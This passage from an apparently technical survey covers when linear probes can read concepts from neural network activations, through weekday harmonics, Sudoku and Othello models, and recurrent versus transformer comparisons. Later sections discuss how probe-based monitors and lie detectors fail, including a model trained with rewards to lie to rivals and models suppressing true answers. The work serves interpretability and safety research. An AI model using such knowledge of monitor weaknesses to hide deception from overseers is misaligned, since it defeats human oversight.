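The weekday circle shows what goes wrong when a representation keeps only low frequencies. Suppose the representation of day $k$, where $k$ runs from $0$ for Monday to $6$ for Sunday, consists of the two numbers $\cos(2\pi k/7)$ and $\sin(2\pi k/7)$.

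A linear probe can detect Tuesday by using Tuesday's point as its weights. Tuesday then scores 1, Monday and Wednesday score 0.62, and the other days score below zero, so any threshold between 0.62 and 1 separates Tuesday from the rest.

A straight line cannot separate the days correctly when the label alternates, with "yes" on Monday, Wednesday, Friday and Sunday. The line crosses the circle of days at most twice, so it can only separate one unbroken run of days from the rest, but the label switches six times between Monday and Sunday. The best line gets five of the seven days right.

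The label becomes readable if the representation also contains the third harmonic, a wave that completes three cycles per week:

| Day | Label | $\cos(6\pi k/7 + 3\pi/7)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | yes | 0.22 |
| Tuesday | no | −0.62 |
| Wednesday | yes | 0.90 |
| Thursday | no | −1.00 |
| Friday | yes | 0.90 |
| Saturday | no | −0.62 |
| Sunday | yes | 0.22 |

A threshold at zero now gets every day right. The second harmonic would not have been enough, because a sum of waves with at most $n$ cycles per week crosses any threshold at most $2n$ times per week. There are $2^7 = 128$ ways to label the seven days "yes" or "no", and the number that a linear probe can read depends on which waves the representation keeps:

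| Cycles per week | Readable labels |
|---|---|
| 1 | 44 |
| 1 and 2 | 114 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 128 |

The 14 labels that need the third harmonic are the alternating ones.

Dropping the faster waves loses no information about the day, because the seven days still have seven different positions and a nonlinear decoder could recover any label from them. A preference for low frequencies can therefore entangle a concept without removing it.

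### Why slow waves dominate

Word counts can explain why slow waves dominate the calendar circles, without any appeal to architecture. In ordinary text, how often two months appear near each other depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) proves that, given this pattern, a word embedding model, which learns one vector per word from such counts, arranges the months in waves. These models form the same circles as language models, even though they have no attention and no deep stack of layers.

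If co-occurrence decays exponentially with distance, the variance of the wave with $n$ cycles is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1 + \pi^2\sigma^2 n^2}$$

for a large number of evenly spaced words, where a larger $\sigma$ means slower decay. For only seven words and slow decay, the third harmonic has about a fifth of the variance of the first. A probe that reads it therefore needs about five times the squared weight length, by the formula for variance shares given earlier.

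The circle of months remained even when Karkada and colleagues removed all co-occurrences between months, because words such as "ski" also carry information about the season. Their predictions match the activations of large language models well, though their proof covers only word embeddings.

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extended the theory to other symmetries, such as those of musical chords and of positions on a sphere. In their theory, the data determine how the waves rank by variance, and an architecture whose embedding has too few dimensions loses the lowest-ranked ones. They also reanalysed the activations of seven language models for the names of celestial objects. In five of them, the strongest components were patterns on the sphere, ordered from slowly to rapidly varying.

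### A Sudoku solver that tracks groups

In Sudoku, a solver fills an 81-cell grid so that each row, column and three-by-three box contains every digit from 1 to 9 once. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step Sudoku solutions. It solved 97.5% of new puzzles. They then probed its activations at the marker that follows the last clue.

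| Question for the probe | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Which digit is in this cell? | 80% |
| Which digits could go in this cell if it is empty? | 100% |
| Does this row, column or box contain a 5? (and likewise for the other digits) | 100% |

The activations encode perfectly which digits each row, column and box contains, but a researcher who trained only the per-cell probes would probably conclude that the model represents the board only roughly or stores it nonlinearly.

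A linear probe can read whether a 5 is allowed in a Sudoku cell from whether the cell's row, column and box already contain a 5. Score each group 1 if it has a 5 and 0 otherwise. A 5 is allowed only if the scores sum to 0, so a threshold of 0.5 on the sum separates the two cases. If the direction for "5 is allowed here" is minus the sum of three perpendicular group directions of equal length, the directions for two cells that share one group should have a cosine similarity of 1/3, and those for cells that share two groups should have 2/3. Kniazev and Fijalkow measured about 0.33 and 0.65.

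The same facts don't determine what is in a cell. Here are two ways to place three 5s:

| Cells with a 5 (row, column) | Rows with a 5 | Columns with a 5 | Boxes with a 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1), (2,5), (5,2) | 1, 2, 5 | 1, 2, 5 | top left, top middle, middle left |
| (1,5), (2,2), (5,1) | 1, 2, 5 | 1, 2, 5 | top left, top middle, middle left |

Only one of these boards has a 5 in the top left cell, but the group facts for every row, column and box are the same in both. Even a nonlinear decoder couldn't recover the cell's content from these facts alone. On most boards they narrow down the possibilities, which may be how the per-cell probes reached 80%.

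Kniazev and Fijalkow also changed the three group directions to indicate that the model's next digit was already in that row, column and box. The model's top prediction changed in 99% of cases.

The group probes had a weakness that matters for monitoring. They learned their threshold from emptier boards, and it was wrong later in the solution, when the board had filled up. Their accuracy then fell towards zero, but their AUROC in the middle layers stayed at 1.0, which means the directions still ranked the cases perfectly.

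The Sudoku model and OthelloGPT are both eight-layer transformers with eight attention heads per layer and similar widths, yet OthelloGPT encodes individual squares and the Sudoku model encodes groups. The difference must come mainly from the games, although nobody has varied the architecture on the Sudoku task.

### Probes fitted to curves and combinations

A nonlinear probe can find concepts that a linear one misses, but it may be computing the answer itself. For example, if the activations encode whether a disc is "mine" and whose turn it is, the probe can work out the disc's colour even if the network never does. Two newer methods look for more structure than a single direction but still read the activations only through weighted sums.

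The Manifold Probe, which Modell (2026) introduced in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, puts the flexibility in the label. Suppose that $x_i$ is the activation for a song and $z_i$ is its release year. An ordinary linear probe predicts $z_i$. Modell's method chooses a function $f$ of the year together with the probe's weights, by minimising

$$\sum_i \left(f(z_i) - w \cdot x_i - b\right)^2 + \lambda_w \|w\|^2 + \lambda_f \int f''(z)^2\, dz.$$

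The function must have mean 0 and variance 1, because otherwise $f = 0$ would fit perfectly. The penalties discourage large weights and wiggly functions. Each further function must be uncorrelated with the earlier ones. A second regression then finds the direction in which the activations move as each function changes, and together these directions trace out the curve.

The function $f$ depends only on the year, so it can't extract anything from the activations. Modell also tested every prediction on songs, films and books that the method hadn't trained on. In Llama 2-7b, the activations encoded some functions of the release date more precisely than the date itself. Linear probes roughly separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s, and a similar analysis of places separated many US states. Moving activations along the time curve changed the years the model gave for famous works, so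 the model uses at least part of this structure.

The penalty on rapidly varying functions biases the method toward low frequencies. It could miss a label such as "released in an odd year", which changes every year, so failing to find such a function is weak evidence that the network lacks it.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) returned to OthelloGPT in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*. An ordinary linear probe treats "C3 is mine" and "C4 is mine" as unrelated. Their probe learns a vector $r_s$ for each square and a vector $f_c$ for each possible content, and scores a combination as

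$$r_s^\top B(h)\, f_c,$$

where $B(h)$ is a matrix whose entries are weighted sums of the activation $h$. For any particular square and content, the score is still a weighted sum of activations. The probe reached 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for separate linear probes. The vectors for the squares reflected the rows and columns of the board, and editing activations with the probe changed the predicted moves as expected.

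Most of the saving in parameters is not evidence of shared structure, because only the differences between the three scores for a square matter. Two directions per square are therefore enough, or 128 in total, which alone reduces the count to 65,536. With 64 numbers per square vector and two per content vector, the new probe can reproduce any set of linear probes. The evidence for shared structure is that 52 numbers per square were enough, rather than 64, and that the square vectors reflected the board's layout even though the probe's design included no information about it.

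Both methods read the activations through weighted sums, so they would have failed on the original Othello labels, "black" and "white", just as the linear probes did. They would have needed the labels "mine" and "yours" instead.

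## Do different architectures trained on the same data make the same concepts readable?

Transformers and newer recurrent models make many of the same concepts readable when trained on the same text. The clearest failures are in an older recurrent design and in very small recurrent networks. In both cases, one change to the network or to how it produces its output made the concept much easier for a linear probe to read. However, few of these comparisons use linear probes, and fewer still hold everything but the architecture fixed.

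### Sequences stored by size

Recurrent networks, such as LSTMs, store information about a sequence in a fixed-size list of numbers called the state. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), a common recurrent design, to read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then repeat them. They kept the task, data and training method fixed and varied the number of units in the state.

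The largest networks gave each position in the sequence its own set of directions. The smallest used the same directions for every position and stored each token at a smaller scale than the one before. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, and they built a toy version in which the state after reading tokens with vectors $x_1, x_2, x_3, \dots$ is

$$h = x_1 + 0.4\,x_2 + 0.16\,x_3 + \dots$$

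The later scales add up to less than 0.67, so the first token always dominates. The network outputs that token, receives it back as its next input, and subtracts it from the state. The second token then dominates, and the process repeats.

To see why a linear probe struggles with this, suppose there are only two tokens, $a$ and $b$, with perpendicular directions. For sequences of three tokens, the state has these values along the direction for $a$:

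| Sequence | Value | First is $a$? | Second is $a$? | Third is $a$? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $bbb$ | 0 | no | no | no |
| $bba$ | 0.16 | no | no | yes |
| $bab$ | 0.40 | no | yes | no |
| $baa$ | 0.56 | no | yes | yes |
| $abb$ | 1.00 | yes | no | no |
| $aba$ | 1.16 | yes | no | yes |
| $aab$ | 1.40 | yes | yes | no |
| $aaa$ | 1.56 | yes | yes | yes |

The value along $b$ is always 1.56 minus the value along $a$, so it adds no information, and a linear probe can only set a threshold on the value along $a$. The best threshold gets all eight sequences right for the first token, six for the second and five for the third. As the value along $a$ rises, the correct answer flips more often for later tokens, so later tokens are higher-frequency functions of the state.

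Each probe of the trained GRUs had to decode the whole sequence from the state at the end of the input. The last column is for GRUs that did not receive their own outputs while repeating the sequence.

| Units | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Peeling probe | Linear probe, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1% | 2% | 92% | 31% |
| 64 | 1% | 4% | 97% | 89% |
| 128 | 31% | 55% | 100% | 98% |
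| 256 | 89% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| 512 | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The peeling probe, which removes one token at a time as the network does, shows that the smallest GRUs stored nearly everything. An ordinary nonlinear probe recovered almost none of it, so when a nonlinear probe fails to find a concept, that is weak evidence that the concept is absent.

Wider states were easier to read, but limited width doesn't fully explain the onion. A GRU without feedback can't peel the onion, yet a 64-unit GRU trained that way still solved the task, and a linear probe could mostly read its state. So 64 units were enough for either kind of storage, and whether the network had feedback determined which one it learned.

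Csordás and colleagues tested only GRUs, but they suspect that other recurrent networks, and perhaps transformers, could learn onion representations too. An onion representation is useful only if the network needs the items in order or in reverse, because it can't reach an inner layer of the onion directly.

### The last digit of a number

The best-controlled comparison on real text is about numbers. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer, an LSTM, Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet on the same 10 billion tokens with the same tokenizer. Mamba-2 is a state-space model, which compresses earlier tokens into a fixed-size state instead of using attention, and Gated DeltaNet is a related recurrent design.

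The tokenizer has a single token for each whole number from 0 to 999. Fu and colleagues trained linear probes on the tokens' embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, to predict the remainder when the number is divided by 2, 5, 10 and so on. The remainder after division by 10 is the last digit. They tested the probes on numbers held out from probe training, and scored them so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. These are the scores for the last digit with two optimisers, AdamW and Muon:

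| Model | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 72 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 70 | 78 |
| Mamba-2 | 80 | 77 |
| LSTM | about 0 | not trained |

The transformer did best with Muon, and Mamba-2 did best with AdamW, so the three newer designs have no fixed ranking. The LSTM is the exception. Its embeddings contained waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10, like the others', and its period-10 waves were stronger than the transformer's.

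A linear probe may fail to read a number's last digit even when the waves that repeat every ten numbers are strong. Fu and colleagues proved that, when numbers are grouped by last digit, the total strength of these waves depends only on how far apart the ten group averages are. For a probe to tell the groups apart, the numbers within each group must also lie close together along the directions that separate the averages.

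For example, suppose the embedding of $n$ were just $n$. Numbers ending in 0 would average 495, and numbers ending in 9 would average 504. If the embedding contained only the last digit, the averages would be 0 and 9, which are also 9 apart. The total strength at period 10 would be the same in both cases. A linear probe could read the last digit perfectly from the second embedding, but could get at most 10.9% right on the first, because numbers with each last digit are spread across the whole line.

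In the LSTM, the variation within each class was much larger than the differences between classes. The pattern of waves closely resembled the one in how often each number appears in the training text, so the embeddings may reflect little more than those counts. Round numbers are common, which produces a wave of period 10, but knowing how common a number is hardly helps to distinguish a number ending in 3 from one ending in 7.

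Adding residual connections to the LSTM raised its score from chance to 85 for odd versus even, and to 39 for the last digit. This is strong evidence that a single architectural component can affect what a probe reads, because the data and objective stayed the same. The LSTM's smaller size can't explain the change, since residual connections add no weights. They may have helped by making the network easier to train, rather than by favouring a particular layout. But an LSTM with 4 layers instead of 12, which should also be easier to train, still scored at chance.

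Even in the transformer, some of the information was entangled. Linear probes predicted the last digit correctly for about 87% of numbers, but the remainder after division by 5 for only about 71%. The last digit determines this remainder, so converting the predicted digit into a remainder would have been correct for at least about 87% of numbers. Predicting the remainder directly was less accurate because a linear probe has to group numbers ending in 3 with those ending in 8, and likewise for every other pair of digits that differ by 5.

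### Data and tokenizer

The same transformer could fail almost as badly as the LSTM when Fu and colleagues changed its training data. The table gives the transformer's scores for the last digit with Muon.

| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85 |
| At most eight numbers visible together | 77 |
| Only one number visible at a time | 45 |
| Only the current and previous tokens visible | 41 |
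| Numbers swapped with those from other texts | 29 |
| Each number replaced by a random draw with the same overall frequencies | about 0 |

The waves survived all of these changes, but readability depended on how numbers occurred with words and with each other.

When the training data consisted only of addition problems, whether probes could read remainders depended on the tokenizer. If it split long numbers into three-digit chunks, the network had to compute each chunk of the answer modulo 1,000, which required getting the last digit right when the sum wrapped around. Probes on these networks read remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. If every number was a single token, nothing wrapped around, and the probes stayed near chance. Switching to base 15 made remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15 readable instead. So data and tokenization made more difference than the choice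 among the three newer architectures.

### Features in Mamba and Pythia

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared a wider range of concepts than remainders. They trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of the transformer Pythia-160M and of Mamba-130M, which have the same activation length, tokenizer and training text. A feature in a sparse autoencoder is a weighted sum of activations with a threshold, so it works like a linear probe trained without labels. If a feature in one model closely tracks a feature in the other, the same concept is linearly readable in both.

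For each Pythia feature, Wang and colleagues found the Mamba feature that correlated best with it over a million tokens. They also ran two comparisons that didn't change the architecture:

| Compared with Pythia-160M | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Mamba-130M | 0.74 |
| Pythia trained from a different random seed | 0.76 |
| The same Pythia with a second set of autoencoders | 0.81 |

Changing the architecture therefore reduced how well the models matched only slightly more than changing the seed did. The true difference may be a little larger, because Mamba has twice as many layers and so there were twice as many candidate matches.

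More than 30% of the Pythia features had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95, and most of these were simple features that respond to a single token. Complex features matched less well, but this was also true between the two Pythias, so architecture may not be the reason. Some features differed more than the averages suggest. For about a tenth of them, the correlation was either more than 0.22 lower or more than 0.14 higher in Mamba than in the second Pythia.

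*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, 2026) reports that 99.98% of Mamba-130M's features align with a feature in the smaller transformer Pythia-70M. This is much weaker evidence than it sounds, because the paper counts features as aligned if their overlap is above 0.35, and the highest overlap for any feature was 0.41. Overlap here is the number of tokens on which both features are active, divided by the number on which at least one is. If two features are each active on 100 tokens, an overlap of 0.35 means they share only about 52 of them.

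Nagaraj and colleagues chose the threshold after looking at the same data, and had no random baseline for how much overlap to expect by chance. The overlap could be high without any shared meaning. For example, a Pythia feature that is active on every token has an overlap of 0.38 with any Mamba feature that is active on 38% of tokens. The Mamba dictionary also had only 12,288 features to Pythia's 32,768, so each Mamba feature had many possible matches.

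### Where is the answer?

In *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025) used linear probes on pretrained transformers, state-space and related recurrent models, and hybrids that combine attention with recurrence. The models had to find an item in a long text, such as one entry in a list of 35 key-value pairs. The probes predicted the item's position in the text from the last token's activation.

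On average, this location was easier to read from transformers than from the recurrent models, and it was also easy to read from hybrids. This makes sense, because attention gives the last token direct access to the answer, whereas in a recurrent model the answer must be retrieved from a compressed summary. *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz, 2026) proves a related result about capability. In that paper's setting, attention can look up items by content with exponentially less width than one class of state-space models, while state-space models do best at maintaining a running estimate. However, only some of the models that Hoang and colleagues probed had the same training data, so their averages mix the effect of architecture with other differences.

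They also measured how many directions a text's token activations spread over. At the output, this number was 87% of its highest value in any layer for transformers and 55% for the recurrent models. But when they replaced the trained weights with random ones, the recurrent models' activations spread over more directions at the output than the transformers' did. The late narrowing therefore came from training and can't be inferred from the recurrent design alone.

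### Keeping track of a game

Two studies compared how well architectures trained on matched data keep track of a changing situation. Both are relevant to what the networks represent, though neither compared linear probes.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained five architectures on sequences of steps left and right along a line with five positions. They then gave each position a random yes-or-no label and fine-tuned the networks to predict the labels from a few examples. A network that relies on position should give the same answer for any two sequences that end in the same place. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer scored 0.48, a plain recurrent network and Mamba each scored 0.57, Mamba-2 scored 0.62, and the LSTM scored 0.78.

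The ranking was different for Othello, where the transformer scored highest of the pretrained networks on the same test, at 0.70. But a transformer without earlier training on Othello scored 0.71, so having learned to predict moves didn't help. Vafa and colleagues found that the networks tended to treat different boards alike if the boards allowed the same moves. Fine-tuning changes the network's weights, so a low score doesn't mean a probe on the original activations would fail. As described earlier, linear probes on another Othello transformer could read the board almost perfectly.

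In *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, Walker and Lyons (2026) trained a transformer and three recent recurrent designs on the same 10 million human chess games. After every move, the networks had to output the full position, including whose turn it was and which castling moves remained available. The table shows how often each network got every detail right in new human games.

| Parameters | Transformer | Recurrent models |
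|---|---|---|
| About 3 million | 27% | 41–52% |
| About 8 million | 74% | 97–99% |
| About 18 million | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| About 40 million | 99.96% | 99.95–99.99% |

At the smallest size, every network had only one layer. With one layer, a recurrent network can still update the position move by move, but a transformer has to work it out from all the moves at once. The gap closed in networks with more layers and units.

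The gap partly reopened when the moves were random but legal, so networks that do equally well on familiar inputs can still differ on unfamiliar ones. In random games as short as the human ones, the largest networks were right 97 to 99% of the time. Gated DeltaNet came second among the four in these games but last in full-length random games, which are much longer. There it was right only 61% of the time, compared with 73% for the transformer.

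Walker and Lyons trained the networks to output the position. A network's success therefore shows that its architecture can learn to represent the position, but not whether a network trained only to predict moves would make the position readable.

### Do representations converge with scale?

The closing gap in chess fits the Platonic representation hypothesis. Huh and colleagues observed that vision and language models represent the same things more similarly as they get larger, and proposed that the models are converging on a shared model of reality. If this is right, architecture should matter less to what a probe can read as models get larger.

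In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) proved a version of the hypothesis for networks that learn by giving similar activations to paired inputs. If one network learns from pairs of photographs and another from pairs of captions, and both sets of pairs link the same states of the world, the two training problems are the same except for a change of coordinates. The networks' best solutions then differ only by a rotation, provided that the best solution to each problem is unique apart from rotation.

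If two networks' representations differ only by a rotation, the same concepts are linearly readable in both, with the same variance shares. A probe would then need the same number of labels for a concept in either network. But the proof assumes that every network finds the best solution. Architecture could prevent this, so the theorem doesn't establish whether real architectures converge.

The theory also suggests that scaling up language models is an inefficient way to make them converge with image models. Next-token prediction in effect pairs the beginning of a document with its continuation, which shares its wording and style as well as its content. Nothing in an image model's training favours representing the wording. Balestriero and LeCun measured what share of an item's ten nearest neighbours were the same in a text model as in the image model DINOv2. The share was 15% for a language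 model with 72 billion parameters and 18% for a text model with 109 million parameters trained on pairs of different texts about the same scene. Chance is about 1%. The training pairs mattered more than size, but the overlap was small for both models.

Among language models, the evidence for convergence is stronger for some concepts than others. Fu and colleagues probed eight pretrained models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, including the state-space models Mamba-2.8B and Falcon-Mamba-7B. Probes on all eight scored above 99 for the last digit. For the remainder after division by 3, scores ranged from chance in GPT-2 to 99 or more in Mamba-2.8B and Llama-3-8B. Falcon-Mamba-7B reached only 49. For division by 7, only the largest model scored far above chance. These differences don't match the split between transformers and state-space models, and they may come from training data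 as well as size.

Prominent features may also converge before weak ones do. Under Balestriero and LeCun's theory, when two networks learn from somewhat different pairs, the directions that stand out clearly from the rest remain similar, but directions near the limit of what the network can keep need not match at all. Two models could therefore match on most common features and still differ on a rare concept that a safety monitor is meant to detect.

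## What does a probe's success or failure establish?

A linear probe that scores well on new inputs may be tracking a different feature that happens to match the labels, and the network may not use what the probe reads. A low score is harder to interpret because it may result from the representation, the labels or the number of examples. It is evidence about architecture only once a researcher has ruled out the other explanations.

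### Probes that memorise

A probe has its own weights, so it can learn things that the network didn't. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this for probes that predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an LSTM language model. Its control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. Because the tags are random, a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

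| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger nonlinear probe scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and over 20 points higher on the random tags, so its small advantage on the real task is not evidence that ELMo encodes part of speech nonlinearly. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Accuracy may be higher on the first layer only because word identity is easier to read there, and a word's identity often indicates its part of speech.

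Low selectivity doesn't prove a probe is bad, though. The random tags depend on word identity, which the activations encode, so a probe can do well on the control task by reading the representation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes this objection about a method that scored 74% on random tags. Selectivity ranked it worst of the methods compared, which contradicted the paper's other tests. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks differ too much from language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best solution is a lookup table.

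A control is most useful when it tests for a specific shortcut that the probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning leads to the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning lead to the right answer more often, so a probe could score well by reading position alone. The paper therefore trains control probes on labels shuffled only among activations from the same position. The real probes' AUROC exceeded the control probes' by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they read more than position.

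An untrained copy of the network is another common baseline. Probes can often read features from a network with random weights, as in the image networks described earlier, so only the improvement over the untrained copy is evidence of what training added.

### Labels that always agree

A selective probe can still read the wrong feature. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, and the model should report that bit to an ally and its opposite to a rival. With an ally, the secret bit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on these trials could be reading either. With a rival, they are always opposite, so a probe with an AUROC of $a$ for the secret bit has an AUROC of $1-a$ for the required answer.

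Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals every time. A truth probe trained on ally trials then had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials at the final layer, which is an almost perfect ranking in reverse. A probe trained on both kinds of trial had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's failure doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so including rival trials may not explain the whole gain. It may also have read a copy of the bit from the prompt, rather than anything like a belief.

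The true bit is the XOR of the required answer and the listener's role. If the activations had encoded only those two features, each along its own direction, no linear probe could have read the true bit on both kinds of trial.

Jayabahu also found that retraining a probe for each condition can create differences that aren't in the network. Across 14 system prompts for the same Llama-3.1-8B model, retrained probes had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival trials. A single probe, trained once on a separate reference prompt, stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. On one prompt, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the single probe 0.986, although both were perfect on ally trials.

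The remedy is to train and test on data in which the candidate features disagree. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, using a robot-control model that receives camera images and a written instruction. A linear probe predicted how much of the task remained, with an $R^2$ of 0.95. They then changed the instruction, for example from moving a pear to moving an apple, but kept the images the same. The probe's output barely changed, so it was probably reading progress from the images and ignoring the instruction. After training that included changed instructions, a probe on a later layer did respond to them, but its $R^2$ on ordinary data was only 0.33. Training data that better separated the candidate features also helped the lie detectors in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026).

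### Readable but unused

A network can compute a feature and then ignore it. Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, give the simplest case, in which the weights of a later layer are all zero and erase a distinction that was linearly readable before. To find out whether a network uses what a probe reads, researchers intervene on the activations. If $u$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, they can replace each activation $h$ with

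$$h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u.$$

The probe then gives every input the same score. If the network's behaviour depended on this direction, it should change.

*Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (Ghosh, 2026) applied this test to role-play. When told to answer as a European scholar living in 1500, models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families affirmed 41 to 89% of a set of falsehoods believed at the time, compared with 3 to 6% without the persona. Truth probes also rated the falsehoods as more true under the persona. The paper concludes, however, that the persona does not change the answers by changing the representation of truth that the probes read.

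However, removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect by only 0 to 13%. If the persona had raised the share of affirmed falsehoods from 5% to 60%, for instance, a 13% reduction would leave the share at about 53%. The output of a probe at the position where the model gives its answer correlated with the answer at 0.82 to 0.94, but the probe accounted for only 1 to 18% of the effect. Most of the effect must therefore reach the answer through other parts of the activations. Ghosh is less sure of the mechanism than of the effect, and tested only linear probes. Information about truth could remain in other directions or in a nonlinear form, so the experiment doesn't rule out that the models use it.

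A failed intervention is easier to interpret when a similar one succeeds. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compares two interventions on the language model Minerva-7B, using 25 prompts where the model suppressed a true answer. Removing a probe's direction restored the true answer on none of the prompts, while removing the direction for the false answer's token restored it on 11. The method could therefore work, and the probe's direction was the wrong one to remove.

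Bhardwaj and colleagues also tried and failed to make their robot model act as if it were further along in its task by pushing its activations along a probe's direction. But they took that direction from the first probe, which did not account for the instruction, and the model may use a different direction to represent progress.

### Failures caused by the data

A probe can fail because the concept is absent, entangled or too weak to detect with the number of labels available, but also because the labels are wrong. Wrong labels are a particular problem for lying, because a false statement is a lie only if the model believes it is false. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found in *Did you lie?* that models trained to lie often don't meet this condition, which makes earlier results on lie detectors hard to interpret.

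Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, worked out how much of a probe's low score can be due to the data. They studied probes for demographic attributes, such as whether a text is about a man or a woman. In their model, only a fraction $\alpha$ of the texts, called the purity, contains any evidence of the attribute. The other texts are neutral and have random labels. The activations of texts with evidence form two clusters, one for each group, whose centres are $s$ standard deviations apart. The activations of neutral texts lie halfway between them.

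AUROC compares a random "yes" text with a random "no" text, so there are three cases to add up. Both texts are marked with probability $\alpha^2$. Their scores then differ by $s$ on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, and the order is right with probability $\Phi(s/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. If only one text is marked, the average difference is $s/2$. If neither is, the order is a coin flip. The best possible AUROC is therefore

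$$\alpha^2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt 2}\right) + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{2\sqrt 2}\right) + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2}.$$

| Separation $s$ | All texts marked | 30% marked | 10% marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.921 | 0.647 | 0.551 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.722 | 0.581 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.755 | 0.595 |

Under these assumptions the limit holds for every decoder, linear or not, because nothing can predict a random label.

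In their main experiment, Hai and Li probed six language models for gender, race, religion and age. They made pairs of sentences that differed only in a marker, such as "man" or "woman". When every sentence had a marker, the AUROC was 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and attribute. When only 30% of 300 sentences had one, the AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.73. The formula gives an AUROC of about 0.755 for the estimated separations, which ranged from 8 to 40. Hai and Li attribute the gap between this value and the measured ones to the small training set.

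The large drop resulted from the experiment's design, since 70% of the labels in the second condition were random. But the models were the same in both conditions, so the drop still shows that a probe's score can fall without any change in the model. A perfect score can also mislead, because it doesn't distinguish a separation of 8 from one of 40. When another language model rephrased the sentences, the separations fell by about half or more, while most AUROCs stayed close to 1.

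Purity falls when a researcher applies a concept's label to texts that contain no evidence of the concept, for example by labeling everything a deceptive model writes as "deceptive" when the model deceives in only a few sentences. Rarity alone doesn't lower purity, because a rare concept can have correct labels on every text.

Sample size also limits what a probe can detect. If a probe has learned nothing, its AUROC on $n$ test texts, half from each class, still varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{3n}$. For 300 texts this is 0.033, so an AUROC below about 0.555 isn't significant at the 5% level. With well-separated clusters and low purity $\alpha$, the best AUROC is about $0.5 + \alpha$, so detecting the concept in 300 texts requires evidence in at least 5 or 6% of them. At a purity of 1%, even an ideal probe would need about 9,000 test texts for a 50% chance of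 a significant result. When an audit falls below such limits, Hai and Li recommend reporting it as underpowered instead of concluding that the model is unbiased.

Hai and Li's theory also covers curvature. Suppose the two clusters lie on a sphere of radius $R$. A linear probe depends on the straight-line distance between them, which can't exceed $2R$ however far apart they are along the surface. If the scores have a spread of $\sigma$ within each class, the AUROC is at most about $\Phi(\sqrt{2}\,R/\sigma)$, or 0.92 when $R = \sigma$. Artificial data matched this prediction. When there was noise in every direction, nonlinear probes did no better than linear ones. They couldn't measure curvature precisely in language models, so it is unclear how often curvature limits real probes.

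### What a limited decoder can extract

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined information relative to the decoders that someone is allowed to use. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be a set of decoders, such as all linear probes, and let $f[h](y)$ be the probability that decoder $f$ assigns to the correct label $y$ after seeing the activation $h$. The usable information is

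$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to y) = \min_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](y)\right] - \min_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[h](y)\right],$$

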